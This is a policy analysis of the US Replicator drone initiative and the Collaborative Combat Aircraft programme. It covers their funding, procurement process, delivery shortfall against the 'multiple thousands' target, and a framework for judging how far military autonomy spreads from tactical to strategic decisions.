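# The Replicator Initiative and Collaborative Combat Aircraft: What Was Delivered, How Autonomous It Is, and What That Says About the Spread of Military Autonomy

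## Two drone programmes and the forecast they test

The Replicator initiative and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme are US Department of Defense efforts to bring large numbers of uncrewed machines into the armed forces. Replicator set out to buy thousands of cheap drones for use in the air, at sea and on land. CCA are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Both programmes depend on software to do some of a remote pilot's work, so that one person can direct several machines or a machine can carry on when its radio link fails.

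The two programmes also bear on a wider argument about military AI. Some analysts expect that armed forces which let software handle single engagements will later let it run campaigns and eventually give it a role in decisions about war and peace.

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at a defence-industry conference in Washington. She aimed to field attritable autonomous systems on a scale of "multiple thousands, in multiple domains", within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The military analyst Greenwalt quoted this target to a House subcommittee that October in *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023). "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders accept losing the machine in use, though it may be designed to return. Hicks wanted to counter China's advantage in mass, which she described as more ships, more missiles and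 more forces. America would build its own mass from machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", a phrase that The War Zone's *Replicator Is DOD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement. In a second speech that September, which the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) summarises, she gave the examples of solar-powered sensor pods floating on the ocean, ground vehicles scouting ahead of troops, flocks of small aircraft, and satellites launched scores at a time.

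Five months earlier, on 7 March 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference in Colorado that planners should assume a fleet of 1,000 CCAs. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force planning for 1,000 robotic wingmen*, he assumed two for each of 200 new stealth fighters that the service hoped to buy and two for each of 300 F-35s. Kendall said the figure was a planning assumption for use in analysis, not an inventory objective. His acquisition chief, Andrew Hunter, expected the first aircraft to be useful by the end of the decade, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall outlines clear path for modernizing Air, Space Forces* (2023), Kendall compares CCAs to remotely controlled versions of the targeting pods, jamming pods and weapons that fighters already carry under their wings. Seck's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*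 (2026) still gives 1,000 as the number the service ultimately wants.

Hicks promised a quantity by a set date, whereas Kendall gave his planners a round number to work with. Falling short of Hicks's target would therefore break a promise, which falling short of Kendall's number would not.

### The levels of war

*AFDP 1*, the U.S. Air Force's basic statement of doctrine, defines the three levels into which armed forces sort decisions. Strategic decisions determine why a country fights and with what. Operational decisions determine which courses of action its forces take, in what order and for how long. Tactical decisions determine how they carry out those actions.

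In an imagined war over Taiwan, a fighter pilot makes a tactical decision when a drone flying ahead picks up an enemy ship's radar and the pilot chooses whether to attack now or wait for a clearer picture. The general in charge of the air campaign makes an operational decision to attack air defences for the first four nights and leave the invasion ports until the fifth. The president makes the strategic decisions about whether to fight for the island at all and whether American forces may strike the Chinese mainland.

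The boundaries are not strict. A tactical act can have strategic consequences, which is easy to confuse with the subject here. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. The control software on one side misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and counter-attacks within a split second, starting a war that no leader chose. Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argues on related grounds that confining automated decisions to the tactical level would do little to limit their strategic effects.

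Both arguments may well be right, but neither requires software to take over a strategic decision. In the crisis example, the swarm makes a bad tactical choice that has strategic consequences. The forecast at issue here is that software will move from making tactical decisions to making strategic ones.

### Which functions software performs

Grading weapons on a single scale of autonomy doesn't work very well. The car industry uses such a scale for self-driving, with six levels from none to full.

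Altmann and Sauer discuss both the defensive weapons on warships and the X-47B, an experimental US Navy jet. Neither is clearly more autonomous, because software does the shooting in one case and the flying in the other. Warships have long carried weapons that can identify, track and fire on an incoming missile without human involvement, because a person would be too slow. These weapons are fixed to the ship and fire at a narrow class of objects. The X-47B took off from an aircraft carrier, landed back on it and refuelled in mid-air under software control, but it attacked nothing in those demonstrations.

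It is more useful to go through the jobs involved in using a weapon and ask, for each, whether a person or a program does it:

- **Navigation:** keeping the machine on its route, clear of obstacles, and getting it home. For aircraft the usual term is flight autonomy.
- **Search:** choosing where to look, and moving so that the sensors can see. This falls under mission autonomy, the software that turns a commander's or pilot's instruction into tactics.
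- **Target selection:** settling which of the objects in view is the one to attack. Mission-autonomy software may propose targets without having the authority to choose among them.
- **Engagement:** releasing the weapon or, for a drone that carries its own warhead, diving onto the target.
- **Task allocation:** dividing the work among several machines and dividing it again when one drops out. This is collaborative autonomy.

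A machine can have almost any combination of these. In October 2016 the Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, which it said could make decisions collectively and adapt their formation in flight. Those abilities amount to a good deal of task allocation, but the demonstration involved no choice of whom to kill.

Lawyers and diplomats care most about two items on the list, selecting and attacking targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the "critical functions". The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone can fly itself, search by itself and divide work with other drones and still fall outside that definition, provided that a person authorises each strike. This human authorisation is separate from steering, so a person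 can authorise an attack by a machine that they have no means of flying.

Requiring human authorisation can also give people less control than it seems to. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, object to the standard assurance that no machine will use lethal force without human approval. They argue that algorithms may already have made consequential choices, including where to position the forces, before the request for approval reaches a person. This is a strong reason to ask about every function on the list, including the routine ones.

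Autonomy is also hard to observe in practice because it is mostly software. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one could be a checkbox on a screen. The two may look identical from outside. An observer with a photograph of a drone, its price and its contract still knows rather little about what it does unaided, and a software update could change that behaviour within minutes.

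### The forecast of upward creep

The strongest version of the forecast is that once armed forces accept autonomy in single engagements, it will spread to the running of campaigns and then to national decisions about war, because at every level the side that waits for people to decide will lose to the side that does not. "Upward creep" is a convenient name for this spread.

The argument starts with the cost and limits of a human operator, who can fly only one drone at a time, needs a radio link that the enemy can disrupt, and reacts slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, with manoeuvres too quick and precise for a person to counter. A military that wants many drones that work under jamming therefore has good reason to automate one function after another.

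Hundreds of machines acting at their own pace also produce more events than a headquarters staff can follow, so a commander who wants to coordinate them needs software to sort the reports and propose the next move. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes commanders relying on AI for broader tactical decisions as well as for individual weapons, under pressure to match the speed and scale of the fighting. In this account, each step is a sensible response to the one before, and a machine could end up in charge of a campaign without anyone wanting that.

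Rivalry makes it hard to stop. Robert Work, who held Hicks's post under President Obama, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, with exceptions for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He then conceded, in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that Washington would have to decide how to respond. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes the point further up. Fear that an adversary is delegating operational or strategic decisions, it argues, may do more to speed up such delegation than any real advance in what AI can do. If so, the forecast does not require software to be good at strategy. It requires only that governments suspect each other of using it. (The same paper expects decisions at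 those levels to stay comparatively slow for as long as people want control over them, since somebody has to find out what the various human stakeholders actually want.)

The most persuasive part of the forecast, and the hardest to test, is that no formal handover to machines need ever take place. A president could sign every order and still be choosing from options that software had largely produced. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an Air University article, assumes that political leaders will keep making the strategic decisions. But they will choose among options from operational commanders who share their own decisions with computers. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes the same effect among commanders, who keep their formal authority while algorithms increasingly determine which information they see and which courses of action look feasible in the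 time available.

The far end of the forecast is what some Chinese military thinkers have called a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought to keep up. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that reaching that point might take several decades.

Replicator and CCA are a fair test of the lower end of this chain. The forecast depends on armed forces acquiring autonomous machines in quantity and trusting them, and few countries have had better conditions for this than the United States. Hicks's stated motive, to match a rival that has more of everything, is close to the one the forecast relies on. She personally backed Replicator from near the top of the department. The programme also had substantial funding, though the sum was small by Pentagon standards.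 Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, put the expected cost at about $500 million in the first year and a similar sum in the second. According to Seck, the Air Force has asked Congress for $1.4 billion in CCA development funds for 2027, plus $1.1 billion to buy aircraft. Officials also stated quantities and dates in advance, so outsiders can compare the outcome with those targets.

The two programmes are a limited test of the forecast. Both buy machines for the tactical level, so even complete success would leave the later steps of the argument open. Failure would also be ambiguous, because a programme can miss its numbers over factories, budgets or batteries even if no commander distrusts the software. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also notes that the Pentagon, citing operational security, has released little about particular Replicator systems.

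### Quantity, autonomy and level of command

Much of the confusion in public discussion of these programmes comes from running three separate measurements together.

*Quantity* is the number of machines, which depends on the stage at which they are counted. A drone is on contract when the military has ordered it, delivered when the maker has handed it over, and fielded when a trained unit has it and can use it. Hicks promised fielded systems, and fielding can come years after the order.

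*Autonomy per machine* is the set of functions that software performs in the version the unit has. A company's demonstration video is evidence of what the company can do, but not necessarily of what the unit's version does.

*Level of command* is where in the hierarchy software makes or shapes decisions, whether in the engagement, the campaign, or the capital. The claim of upward creep concerns this measure, whereas the main promises of both programmes were about quantity.

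The measures can vary independently. Suppose an army buys 30,000 small drones, and a soldier steers each one by hand while watching its camera feed. The army has many drones with almost no autonomy, and every decision involved is tactical. Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. According to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, it aims to give military planners AI-assisted planning, decision-support tools and automated workflows. Installing such a program at one regional headquarters would add no drones or weapons, yet it could influence the order in which an entire campaign unfolds. Anyone who tracked military autonomy by counting drones would rank the army far ahead and miss the planning program.

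## How Replicator was set up to buy thousands of drones in two years

In August 2023, Hicks promised thousands of drones within two years. The Pentagon had not yet decided which drones to buy or who would pay for them.

The most detailed account of what followed is by Hicks and Sherman, published in June 2026. Hicks launched Replicator and oversaw it until she left office in January 2025, and Sherman, her speechwriter, proposed its name. They admit to some mistakes, but they have an obvious interest in making the design look sound. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025) offer a partial check in *Is Replicator Replicable?*. They conducted 29 interviews across Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities, and they say more about the programme's difficulties than Hicks and Sherman do, although one of the three had worked at DIU, the office that coordinated the programme.

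### From a commander's request to a purchase

The operational need came from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would direct American forces in a war with China. It had told Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how cheap autonomous drones could help it, and had put the drones at the top of its list for DIU to speed up. But the services buy most of a regional command's equipment, and each has its own priorities. Haley and colleagues found that senior Pentagon leaders saw these drones as "orphans" within the services, because the Navy cared more about ships and submarines, the Air Force about fighters and the Army about long-range weapons.

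Hicks had watched this happen for years, including to a Navy strike drone that ended up as a tanker. In June 2023 her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that the department's leaders back a single type of equipment for a short, fixed period. They called the idea "The Thing" at first. Hicks chose drones, and she and Grady agreed on the plan that summer.

Under that plan, the services nominated systems, many of which they were already funding. DIU brought together staff from across the department to match the nominations with what the regional commands had asked for, and to find out how many the makers could build and at what price. The choices then went to a steering group that Hicks and Grady co-chaired. Its members included the service secretaries and the regional commanders, and it met every three months. Doug Beck, DIU's director, chaired a lower-level group that met about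 once a month to deal with delays. Once Hicks approved a system, the service concerned generally bought it through its own acquisition officials.

The Switchblade 600, the first system the Pentagon named, shows how much of Replicator was about volume. AeroVironment unveiled this one-way attack drone in 2020. According to Haley and colleagues, the Army was already using it and wanted more after seeing how useful such weapons were in Ukraine. That left Replicator with the job of getting many more built quickly.

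### Why approvals ran in parallel

Hicks had 24 months for the whole effort, far less than the ordinary route takes. Greenwalt told the House subcommittee that a formal military requirement typically takes two to three years to get through the system. Getting the money into a budget takes about three more, and a competition to choose a supplier takes almost two. The winner only then starts on a production line, which takes another 18 to 24 months.

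The steering group first met in late September 2023 and had to make its first selections by December. Normally, a regional command confirms that a drone meets its need, then the Joint Staff confirms it, then the service does, each waiting for a memo from the one before. Hicks said in an August 2024 speech that officials instead settled the matter together on a secure call. Meanwhile, other teams estimated factory output and looked for funding and existing contracts they could use.

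With this approach, a late refusal from one office could waste everyone else's effort, but the risk was smaller here because many of the drones already existed. Hicks made a similar point in the same speech, saying that this was nothing like building fighter jets before the design is done.

Haley and colleagues report that Hicks also announced Replicator without a formal requirement, which avoided a process that can take up to two years. DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find a fit among the requirements it had already validated. Haley and colleagues describe this as common practice and judge that skipping the usual process carried negligible risk for commercial products.

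That seems a little generous, given what else they found. A service that receives a new drone has to decide which units get it, train them, write tactics for it and arrange repairs. The services started this planning late because Hicks had consulted them so little before the announcement. The shortcut could therefore speed up delivery without doing much to speed up what Hicks had promised, which was drones that trained units could use.

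When a product needed a new contract, DIU could award one quickly outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. DIU publishes a short statement of the problem and gives companies about ten days to answer in no more than five pages or fifteen slides. The best candidates pitch in person, and DIU then aims to sign a contract within two to three months. The average rose to more than six months in fiscal year 2023 because DIU was handling more competitions than it had expected.

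### Why it had no office or budget line of its own

Congress funds the Pentagon through separate budget lines, each for a stated purpose. By summer 2023 the department had already submitted its 2024 request, so it was too late to add a line for Replicator in the usual way. Hicks could have asked for a flexible fund instead.

The Senate Appropriations Committee made that route look hopeless a month before the launch. In their report of 27 July 2023 on the defence budget, the senators urged caution about loosening financial controls that earlier failures had made necessary. They noted that between 2020 and 2022 the Pentagon had asked to start 39 new programmes in the middle of a budget year, and that the congressional committees had approved 25 of them in full. Blanket permission to start programmes outside the normal cycle, they wrote in a passage that Hicks and Sherman quote, "would undermine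 the constitutional authority of the Congress". They also wanted the services to keep deciding what to buy.

Hicks and Sherman took this as a warning, but also as a sign that the Senate would probably cooperate if Replicator used existing programmes and procedures and the services did the buying. So Replicator got no office or budget line, and DIU became a convener with no authority over the services' programmes.

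The House appropriators were much keener on central funding. They had proposed a $1 billion "hedge portfolio" for DIU to manage, and Hicks considered using it to fund Replicator. She kept quiet about it in public, partly because the president had not requested it and partly because she feared that linking it to Replicator would make the Senate more likely to reject the proposal.

The arrangement also had a managerial reason. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, had used a central task force to get surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman think it worked for that purpose but left the services' buying habits largely unchanged. Hicks wanted to change those habits, so the services had to do the work themselves. The Senate preferred the same arrangement, and it is hard to tell from the founders' account whose preference mattered more.

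Haley and colleagues found that the services' resistance was the largest obstacle DIU faced, and that it peaked when the services discovered they had to come up with much of the money.

### Where the money came from

Replicator's founders planned to take the first year's roughly $500 million from the 2024 budget and, if necessary, from money left over from 2023. For the second year, they could include Replicator in the 2025 budget request from the start.

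The 2024 fiscal year began on 1 October 2023, but Congress did not pass a defence budget for it until March 2024. Until then the Pentagon ran on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely holds spending to the previous year's amounts, line by line. When Hicks approved the first systems in December, Congress had not yet appropriated the money she had hoped to find in the new budget.

Early in 2024 the Pentagon asked to move $300 million to Replicator from accounts that were behind on their spending and had money to spare. Moving money from one purpose to another is called reprogramming. For equipment purchases, it requires the consent of four congressional committees once the sum exceeds $15 million or 20 per cent of the budget line, whichever is less.

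According to Hicks and Sherman, the Senate appropriators then found a quicker way that avoided waiting for all four committees. They cancelled the funding in the accounts that the Pentagon had offered and put it back into the 2024 budget for Replicator. In the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Ms. Granger* (2024), the appropriators put the sum at "more than $200,000,000" and wrote that existing authorities are responsive to new needs "when used purposefully and judiciously". In return, they wanted a briefing within 60 days on how forces would use each system and what it would cost to sustain through 2029.

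It is unclear how these two sums fit together. The Congressional Research Service treats the $300 million request and the $200 million appropriation as separate, which would total $500 million, the founders' estimate for the first year. But if appropriators funded the appropriation from the accounts named in the request, as Hicks and Sherman say, adding the two counts some of the money twice. Hicks and Sherman also say the published figure was deliberately lower than the real one. The safest conclusion is that Congress provided at least $200 million for 2024 and that the full amount is secret.

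On 11 March 2024 Hicks first gave reporters a total for Replicator's funding, about $1 billion over two years. The department's 2025 budget request, released the same day, included $500 million of that.

Congress then failed to pass a regular defence budget for 2025. A continuing resolution funded the Pentagon for the entire year, which had never happened before, and the $500 million did not arrive through the normal budget. A separate spending law, which the president signed on 4 July 2025, included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman believe this was meant to fill the gap. By then, eight weeks remained before the deadline at the end of August. The money could pay for drones already on order or for later ones, but there was hardly enough time to sign a new contract, deliver the drones and train a unit to use them.

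Hicks and Sherman say they designed Replicator to work within the regular budget process, which then broke down. This is true, but their two-year plan needed two reasonably timely budgets in a row, and they had plenty of warning that this was optimistic. By their own count, the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions since 2011, and Haley and colleagues note that it had begun only one fiscal year since 2010 with its regular budget in place.

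The Pentagon seems to have learned from this. In September 2024 it announced Replicator 2, a separate effort to buy defences against small drones, and this time the 24-month period would start only once Congress had provided the money.

### The two tranches and the secrecy around them

Hicks approved the first tranche of systems in December 2023. The Pentagon announced it on 6 May 2024, naming the Switchblade 600 and little else, and the first deliveries followed within weeks.

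Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the second tranche in the summer of 2024, and the Pentagon announced it on 13 November. It included the Altius-600, which Anduril makes in an armed version, and two small reconnaissance drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. Both reconnaissance drones were already on the Defense Innovation Unit's list of products cleared for military use. The second tranche also put more emphasis on software that lets different machines communicate and work together.

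In the second tranche, unlike the first, whoever nominated new hardware had to pay for it, whether that was a service, a regional command or DIU itself. Only the coordinating software was exempt. Hicks wanted nominators to have a stake in what they proposed. She and Sherman report that the rule did not deter anyone, though DIU reduced the burden by paying for the initial competitions for almost all of these systems.

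By November 2024, according to Pentagon figures, officials had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30. Three-quarters of the winners came from outside the traditional defence industry.

The long gaps between approval and announcement were partly deliberate. Hicks wanted China to know Replicator's aim and deadline, because she thought this might deter it, but she wanted to reveal very little else. Chinese state television covered Replicator within days of the launch, in a programme that featured a hologram of her. Before naming a supplier, the Pentagon checked the company's cyber defences and had it strengthen them where necessary.

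Some of the delay was bureaucratic. The programme needed a written guide to what was secret, but DIU had never received the legal authority to classify information because it was set up to work with commercial technology. Another Pentagon office had to issue the guide, which was not ready until spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman concede that they should have anticipated this problem.

The secrecy extended to the budget. Congress and the Pentagon agreed to publish only a rough total for 2024, because individual budget lines would have shown which kinds of drone the department was buying first. The planned quantities of each system are also classified. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the services ordered with what Hicks promised, or work out what a typical Replicator drone cost.

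### The doubts of autumn 2023

Seven weeks after the launch, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee heard from three outside experts. The subcommittee's chairman, Republican Mike Gallagher, said he wanted Replicator to work but warned against paying for it with money meant for long-range anti-ship missiles.

Scharre, the most supportive witness, said in CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023) that the effort was necessary if the armed forces were to stop paying more and more for fewer and fewer weapons. Clark (2023), an analyst at the Hudson Institute, complained that officials had said little about Replicator beyond the number of drones. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he saw no strong analysis behind the kinds of system under consideration and thought the biggest unsolved problem was how the drones would communicate with each other and take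 orders. Hicks did not approve the software to address that problem, part of the second tranche, until the following summer.

Greenwalt made the most specific predictions. He thought the Pentagon could meet Replicator's goals, but only if it exempted the programme from its normal buying and budgeting rules. He thought reprogramming funds would probably take too long, so he suggested using a wartime power that let the department move up to $800 million quickly and notify Congress afterwards.

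He also worried that the funding arrangement might lead some services to nominate complicated projects they had long wanted, even though these were nowhere near ready. Others might hide drones that were ready for production, for fear that a programme that was not selected would lose its money to one that was.

Hicks and Sherman have a reasonable answer to Greenwalt's general criticism. Running the approvals in parallel produced the first selections in under four months, within existing law and far faster than the ordinary route he described. Greenwalt was closer to right about reprogramming. The request took so long that the appropriators bypassed it, and the first money specifically for Replicator arrived nearly seven months into a 24-month programme. The power he recommended, to move money first and tell Congress later, might have been quicker, but the Senate had just objected to something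 close to it.

His worry about incentives is harder to judge because the nominations are secret and outsiders cannot tell what the services held back. The systems the Pentagon has named are mostly mature products, which counts against the idea that the services filled the list with pet projects.

Industry also had complaints. In mid-December 2023 Hicks held an off-the-record meeting with technology executives in California to hear what was stopping them from producing on a larger scale. Days later Politico ran an article that called the programme "disorganized and confusing" in its headline and quoted critics from industry, at least three of whom had been at the meeting. They wanted to know what the Pentagon would buy and with what money. Greenwalt had also predicted this problem, since companies need orders, or at least a clear idea of what is coming, before they pay for factories and staff.

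Hicks and Sherman reply that the article appeared the same week Hicks approved the first tranche, so the process was on schedule even though the critics could not see it. They also point out that other executives defended the programme. The most outspoken was Christian Brose of Anduril, who told the anonymous critics to help or shut up. He was not a neutral judge, since his company later won Replicator contracts.

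The founders now think that stating the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. This information would have helped investors more than engineers, because a company that knows the Pentagon has $1 billion to spend still doesn't know whether to build a factory for flying drones or for boats.

Finally, Greenwalt questioned whether American industry could build thousands of drones suited to the distances of the Pacific, when many of the parts came from outside the United States and its allies. Hicks's advisers had looked at this before the launch and concluded that two years would be enough.

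## What Replicator delivered by August 2025 and afterwards

Replicator fell short of Hicks's promise to put thousands of drones in the hands of troops within two years. By June 2025, about two months before the deadline, it had delivered hundreds and had thousands more on contract, according to T.S. Allen, the Army officer who had been running its first phase at DIU. The exact counts are classified, and no public information shows whether the programme caught up later.

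The first drones reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the launch. Hicks told reporters about the delivery but did not say how many drones it included. That August, within a year of the launch, she announced that the first units had finished training on their new equipment, according to Hicks and Sherman.

Allen described one such unit in a panel discussion on 21 August 2025, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). An Army brigade commander had visited the Replicator office that May. His brigade had no modern drones when he took it over a year earlier, but it now had Switchblade 600 attack drones and two kinds of reconnaissance drone. In recent exercises, he had found them to be some of his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

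### Where the "hundreds" figure comes from

In the same discussion, Allen said that by the time he left, his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" and put thousands more on contract, which were still coming off the assembly line. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". Hicks and Sherman date his departure to June 2025, so his count covers deliveries only up to about two months before the deadline.

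Other publications soon repeated the figure, often without that qualification. MeriTalk, a trade news site, attributed it to "officials familiar with the program" but quoted only Allen for it, and cut the words about when he left. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* attributed the figure to several current and former officials but named only Allen as a source for it. The Pentagon would not confirm the figure.

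The Congressional Research Service then wrote that "one former defense official" had noted that the department had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025, and linked to the Brookings event. The official seems very likely to have been Allen. If so, the wording changed his claim, because he had said "delivered" rather than "fielded" and had been talking about June. The Washington Times (2025) and Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* later cited the Congressional Research Service.

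So the number may have only one source, though it seems to have half a dozen. There could be some independent confirmation, since DefenseScoop may have heard it from officials it didn't name, and The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people. Allen is also a good witness on this point, because he ran the programme and was plainly proud of it, so he had little reason to understate what it had delivered. The claim that Replicator missed its target has separate support from The Wall Street Journal, which reported the miss in September 2025 after an investigation that Asia Times summarises.

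Officials who spoke on the record before the deadline were more optimistic and less specific. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, told the Senate that June that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems". The word "toward" leaves open how many had arrived.

The table lists the public statements about quantity. A dash means that the speaker gave no information on that measure.

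| Date | Speaker or publication | On contract | Delivered | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks | – | – | Target: "multiple thousands" by August 2025 |
| May 2024 | Hicks | – | First deliveries, no number | – |
| August 2024 | Hicks | – | – | First units trained, no number |
| December 2024 | Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director | – | – | On track for thousands |
| January 2025 | Hicks | – | – | On track for the target |
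| June 2025 | Hegseth | – | "Enormous strides toward" multiple thousands | The same phrase covers fielding |
| August 2025 | Allen | Thousands | Hundreds, as of June 2025 | – |
| September 2025 | DefenseScoop, citing several officials | – | Hundreds | – |
| September 2025, repeated January 2026 | Congressional Research Service, citing one former official | – | – | Only hundreds |
| November 2025 | The Washington Times | – | – | Apparently only hundreds |
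| December 2025 | Admiral Samuel Paparo, Indo-Pacific Command | – | No number | No number |
| June 2026 | Hicks and Sherman | – | Cannot say whether enough arrived | – |

### How large the shortfall may have been

Any percentage can only be illustrative, because both the target and the count are secret. Some executives whose companies had Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they never learned the target.

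If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means 200 to 999, then between 10 and 50 per cent of the minimum had arrived when Allen left. With a target of 3,000, the range is 7 to 33 per cent. The shares that arrived on time are the same if deliveries in the last two months were small.

Deliveries in summer 2025 may have been substantial. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that Allen considered the goal on track when he left. Even if the makers had delivered 999 drones between May 2024 and June 2025, they would have averaged fewer than 80 a month, and reaching 2,000 by the end of August would have required more than 330 a month for three months. New production lines sometimes speed up like this, but no official has announced that these did. Allen may also have been counting drones on contract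 towards the goal, which would explain how he could call hundreds of deliveries a success.

### Whether the programme reached its target later

With thousands of systems on contract, Replicator could have passed 2,000 delivered after the deadline simply because the manufacturers kept working. Hicks and Sherman, relying on public information, wrote in June 2026 that the goal "may have indeed been met" by then, but they gave no figure.

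At a conference in California in December 2025, the moderator suggested to Paparo, whose command was Replicator's main customer, that he did not have the drones the programme was supposed to give him. "It's alive. It's alive," Paparo replied, according to the Reagan Foundation's transcript. He said his forces were running simulations, as well as live exercises in secure places outside the Western Pacific. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) takes this to mean wargames, some with existing equipment. Later in his answer, Paparo said progress on this and other efforts was "not enough for me" and that he was paid never to be satisfied.

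He did not dispute that the drones were missing. This is only weak evidence that they were, because a commander who wanted to keep China uncertain might have answered the same way even if he had them.

An independent audit might settle the question, but the only known one is classified and has no redacted version. In July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general began to examine how effectively DIU and the services had chosen systems for Indo-Pacific Command's needs (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2024). The resulting report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems’ Ability* (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2025), is dated 2 September 2025 and covers the first tranche, though the Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as ongoing in January 2026. The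 evaluation's stated subject was the choice of systems, so even the full text may not contain a delivery count.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, does not appear to have published a review of Replicator. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service mentioned a GAO review only as something Congress could request. GAO's *Navy’s Robotic Autonomous Systems* is the closest report, and it covers the Navy's robotic craft in general.

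### The systems known by name

The Pentagon has confirmed four drones by name: the Switchblade 600, the Altius-600, the Ghost-X and the C-100. Allen described the Altius-600 as a Marine Corps loitering munition, meaning a one-way attack drone that can circle while it waits for a target.

Officials have also confirmed that the programme includes uncrewed boats, but haven't named them. The Congressional Research Service says it reportedly includes Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, as well. It also says seven companies are supplying software for autonomy and command and control. Allen also said that Replicator sped up the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper, which he described as more developmental.

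All four publicly confirmed drones are aircraft, but Allen expects historians to conclude that Replicator mattered most at sea, where it helped the Navy buy boats and software to coordinate them. He thought the Navy was on course to have what would probably be the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. If Replicator did matter most at sea, the public list omits the most important part of the programme.

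### What went wrong

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account on 26 September 2025, relying heavily on unnamed people familiar with the programme. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, some of the systems were unreliable, and others cost so much or took so long to make that the Pentagon could not buy enough of them. Some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack. DroneXL (2025), summarising the same investigation, reports that several of the selected systems failed repeatedly in tests.

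Kumar, who had already left DIU, had conceded much of this in public a month earlier. That supports the anonymous officials' account, which needs corroboration because such sources often have grudges. At the Brookings event, she said that Replicator had combined drones that were ready for mass production with "bets" on new ones, and that some of the bets had not achieved everything they needed to within two years. The drones that the Pentagon has named are mostly mature, so they may make Replicator look more successful than it was.

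She also admitted that after Hicks's announcement "we all went to hardware", but the real challenge turned out to be software, which she wished she had thought about earlier. Allen's team spent about six months just collecting the department's scattered test and operational data in a few places where developers could use it.

The public evidence on reliability is thinner. Kumar acknowledged that the department was "blowing up some boats" in tests, and argued that this is what testing is for. Responsible Statecraft describes a test off California in summer 2025 in which a software fault made autonomous boats collide. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software that also works on Replicator. Neither example shows how often the drones delivered to troops failed.

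Responsible Statecraft puts the price of a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000. Kumar said the Pentagon should be aiming for drones that cost $10,000 to $50,000, rather than $150,000 to $200,000. At the higher prices, the $500 million that the founders estimated for the first year would buy between 2,500 and about 3,300 drones, if none of it went on boats, software or spare parts. This calculation is illustrative, but it suggests that the budget left little room for expensive systems.

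Slow production has one well-documented cause. AeroVironment told investors in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in southern California had disrupted its manufacturing and supply chain. Hicks and Sherman mention this disruption but note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers. Kumar recalled that Switchblade production was still in single digits when Replicator took it on, so even a successful expansion started from very low output.

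The remaining explanations come from The Washington Times's anonymous sources. Some in industry said that DIU had favoured newcomers whose products were still prototypes, or that the acquisition process made it almost impossible to get from contract to fielding in time. One former official said the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office. Another said that the services bought fewer drones during the transition, and that DIU had to make its own purchases to compensate. Hegseth's praise in June 2025 doesn't refute the charge of neglect, since officials can praise a programme without giving it priority. A fall in the services' purchases would show up in their budgets, but Replicator's budget details are secret.

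By Allen's figures, thousands of drones were on contract but only hundreds had arrived. If so, most of the gap consisted of orders that factories had not yet filled. Neglect or hostility in the Pentagon could still have delayed the placing of those orders, as the late budgets did.

### The defence that Replicator was about reform

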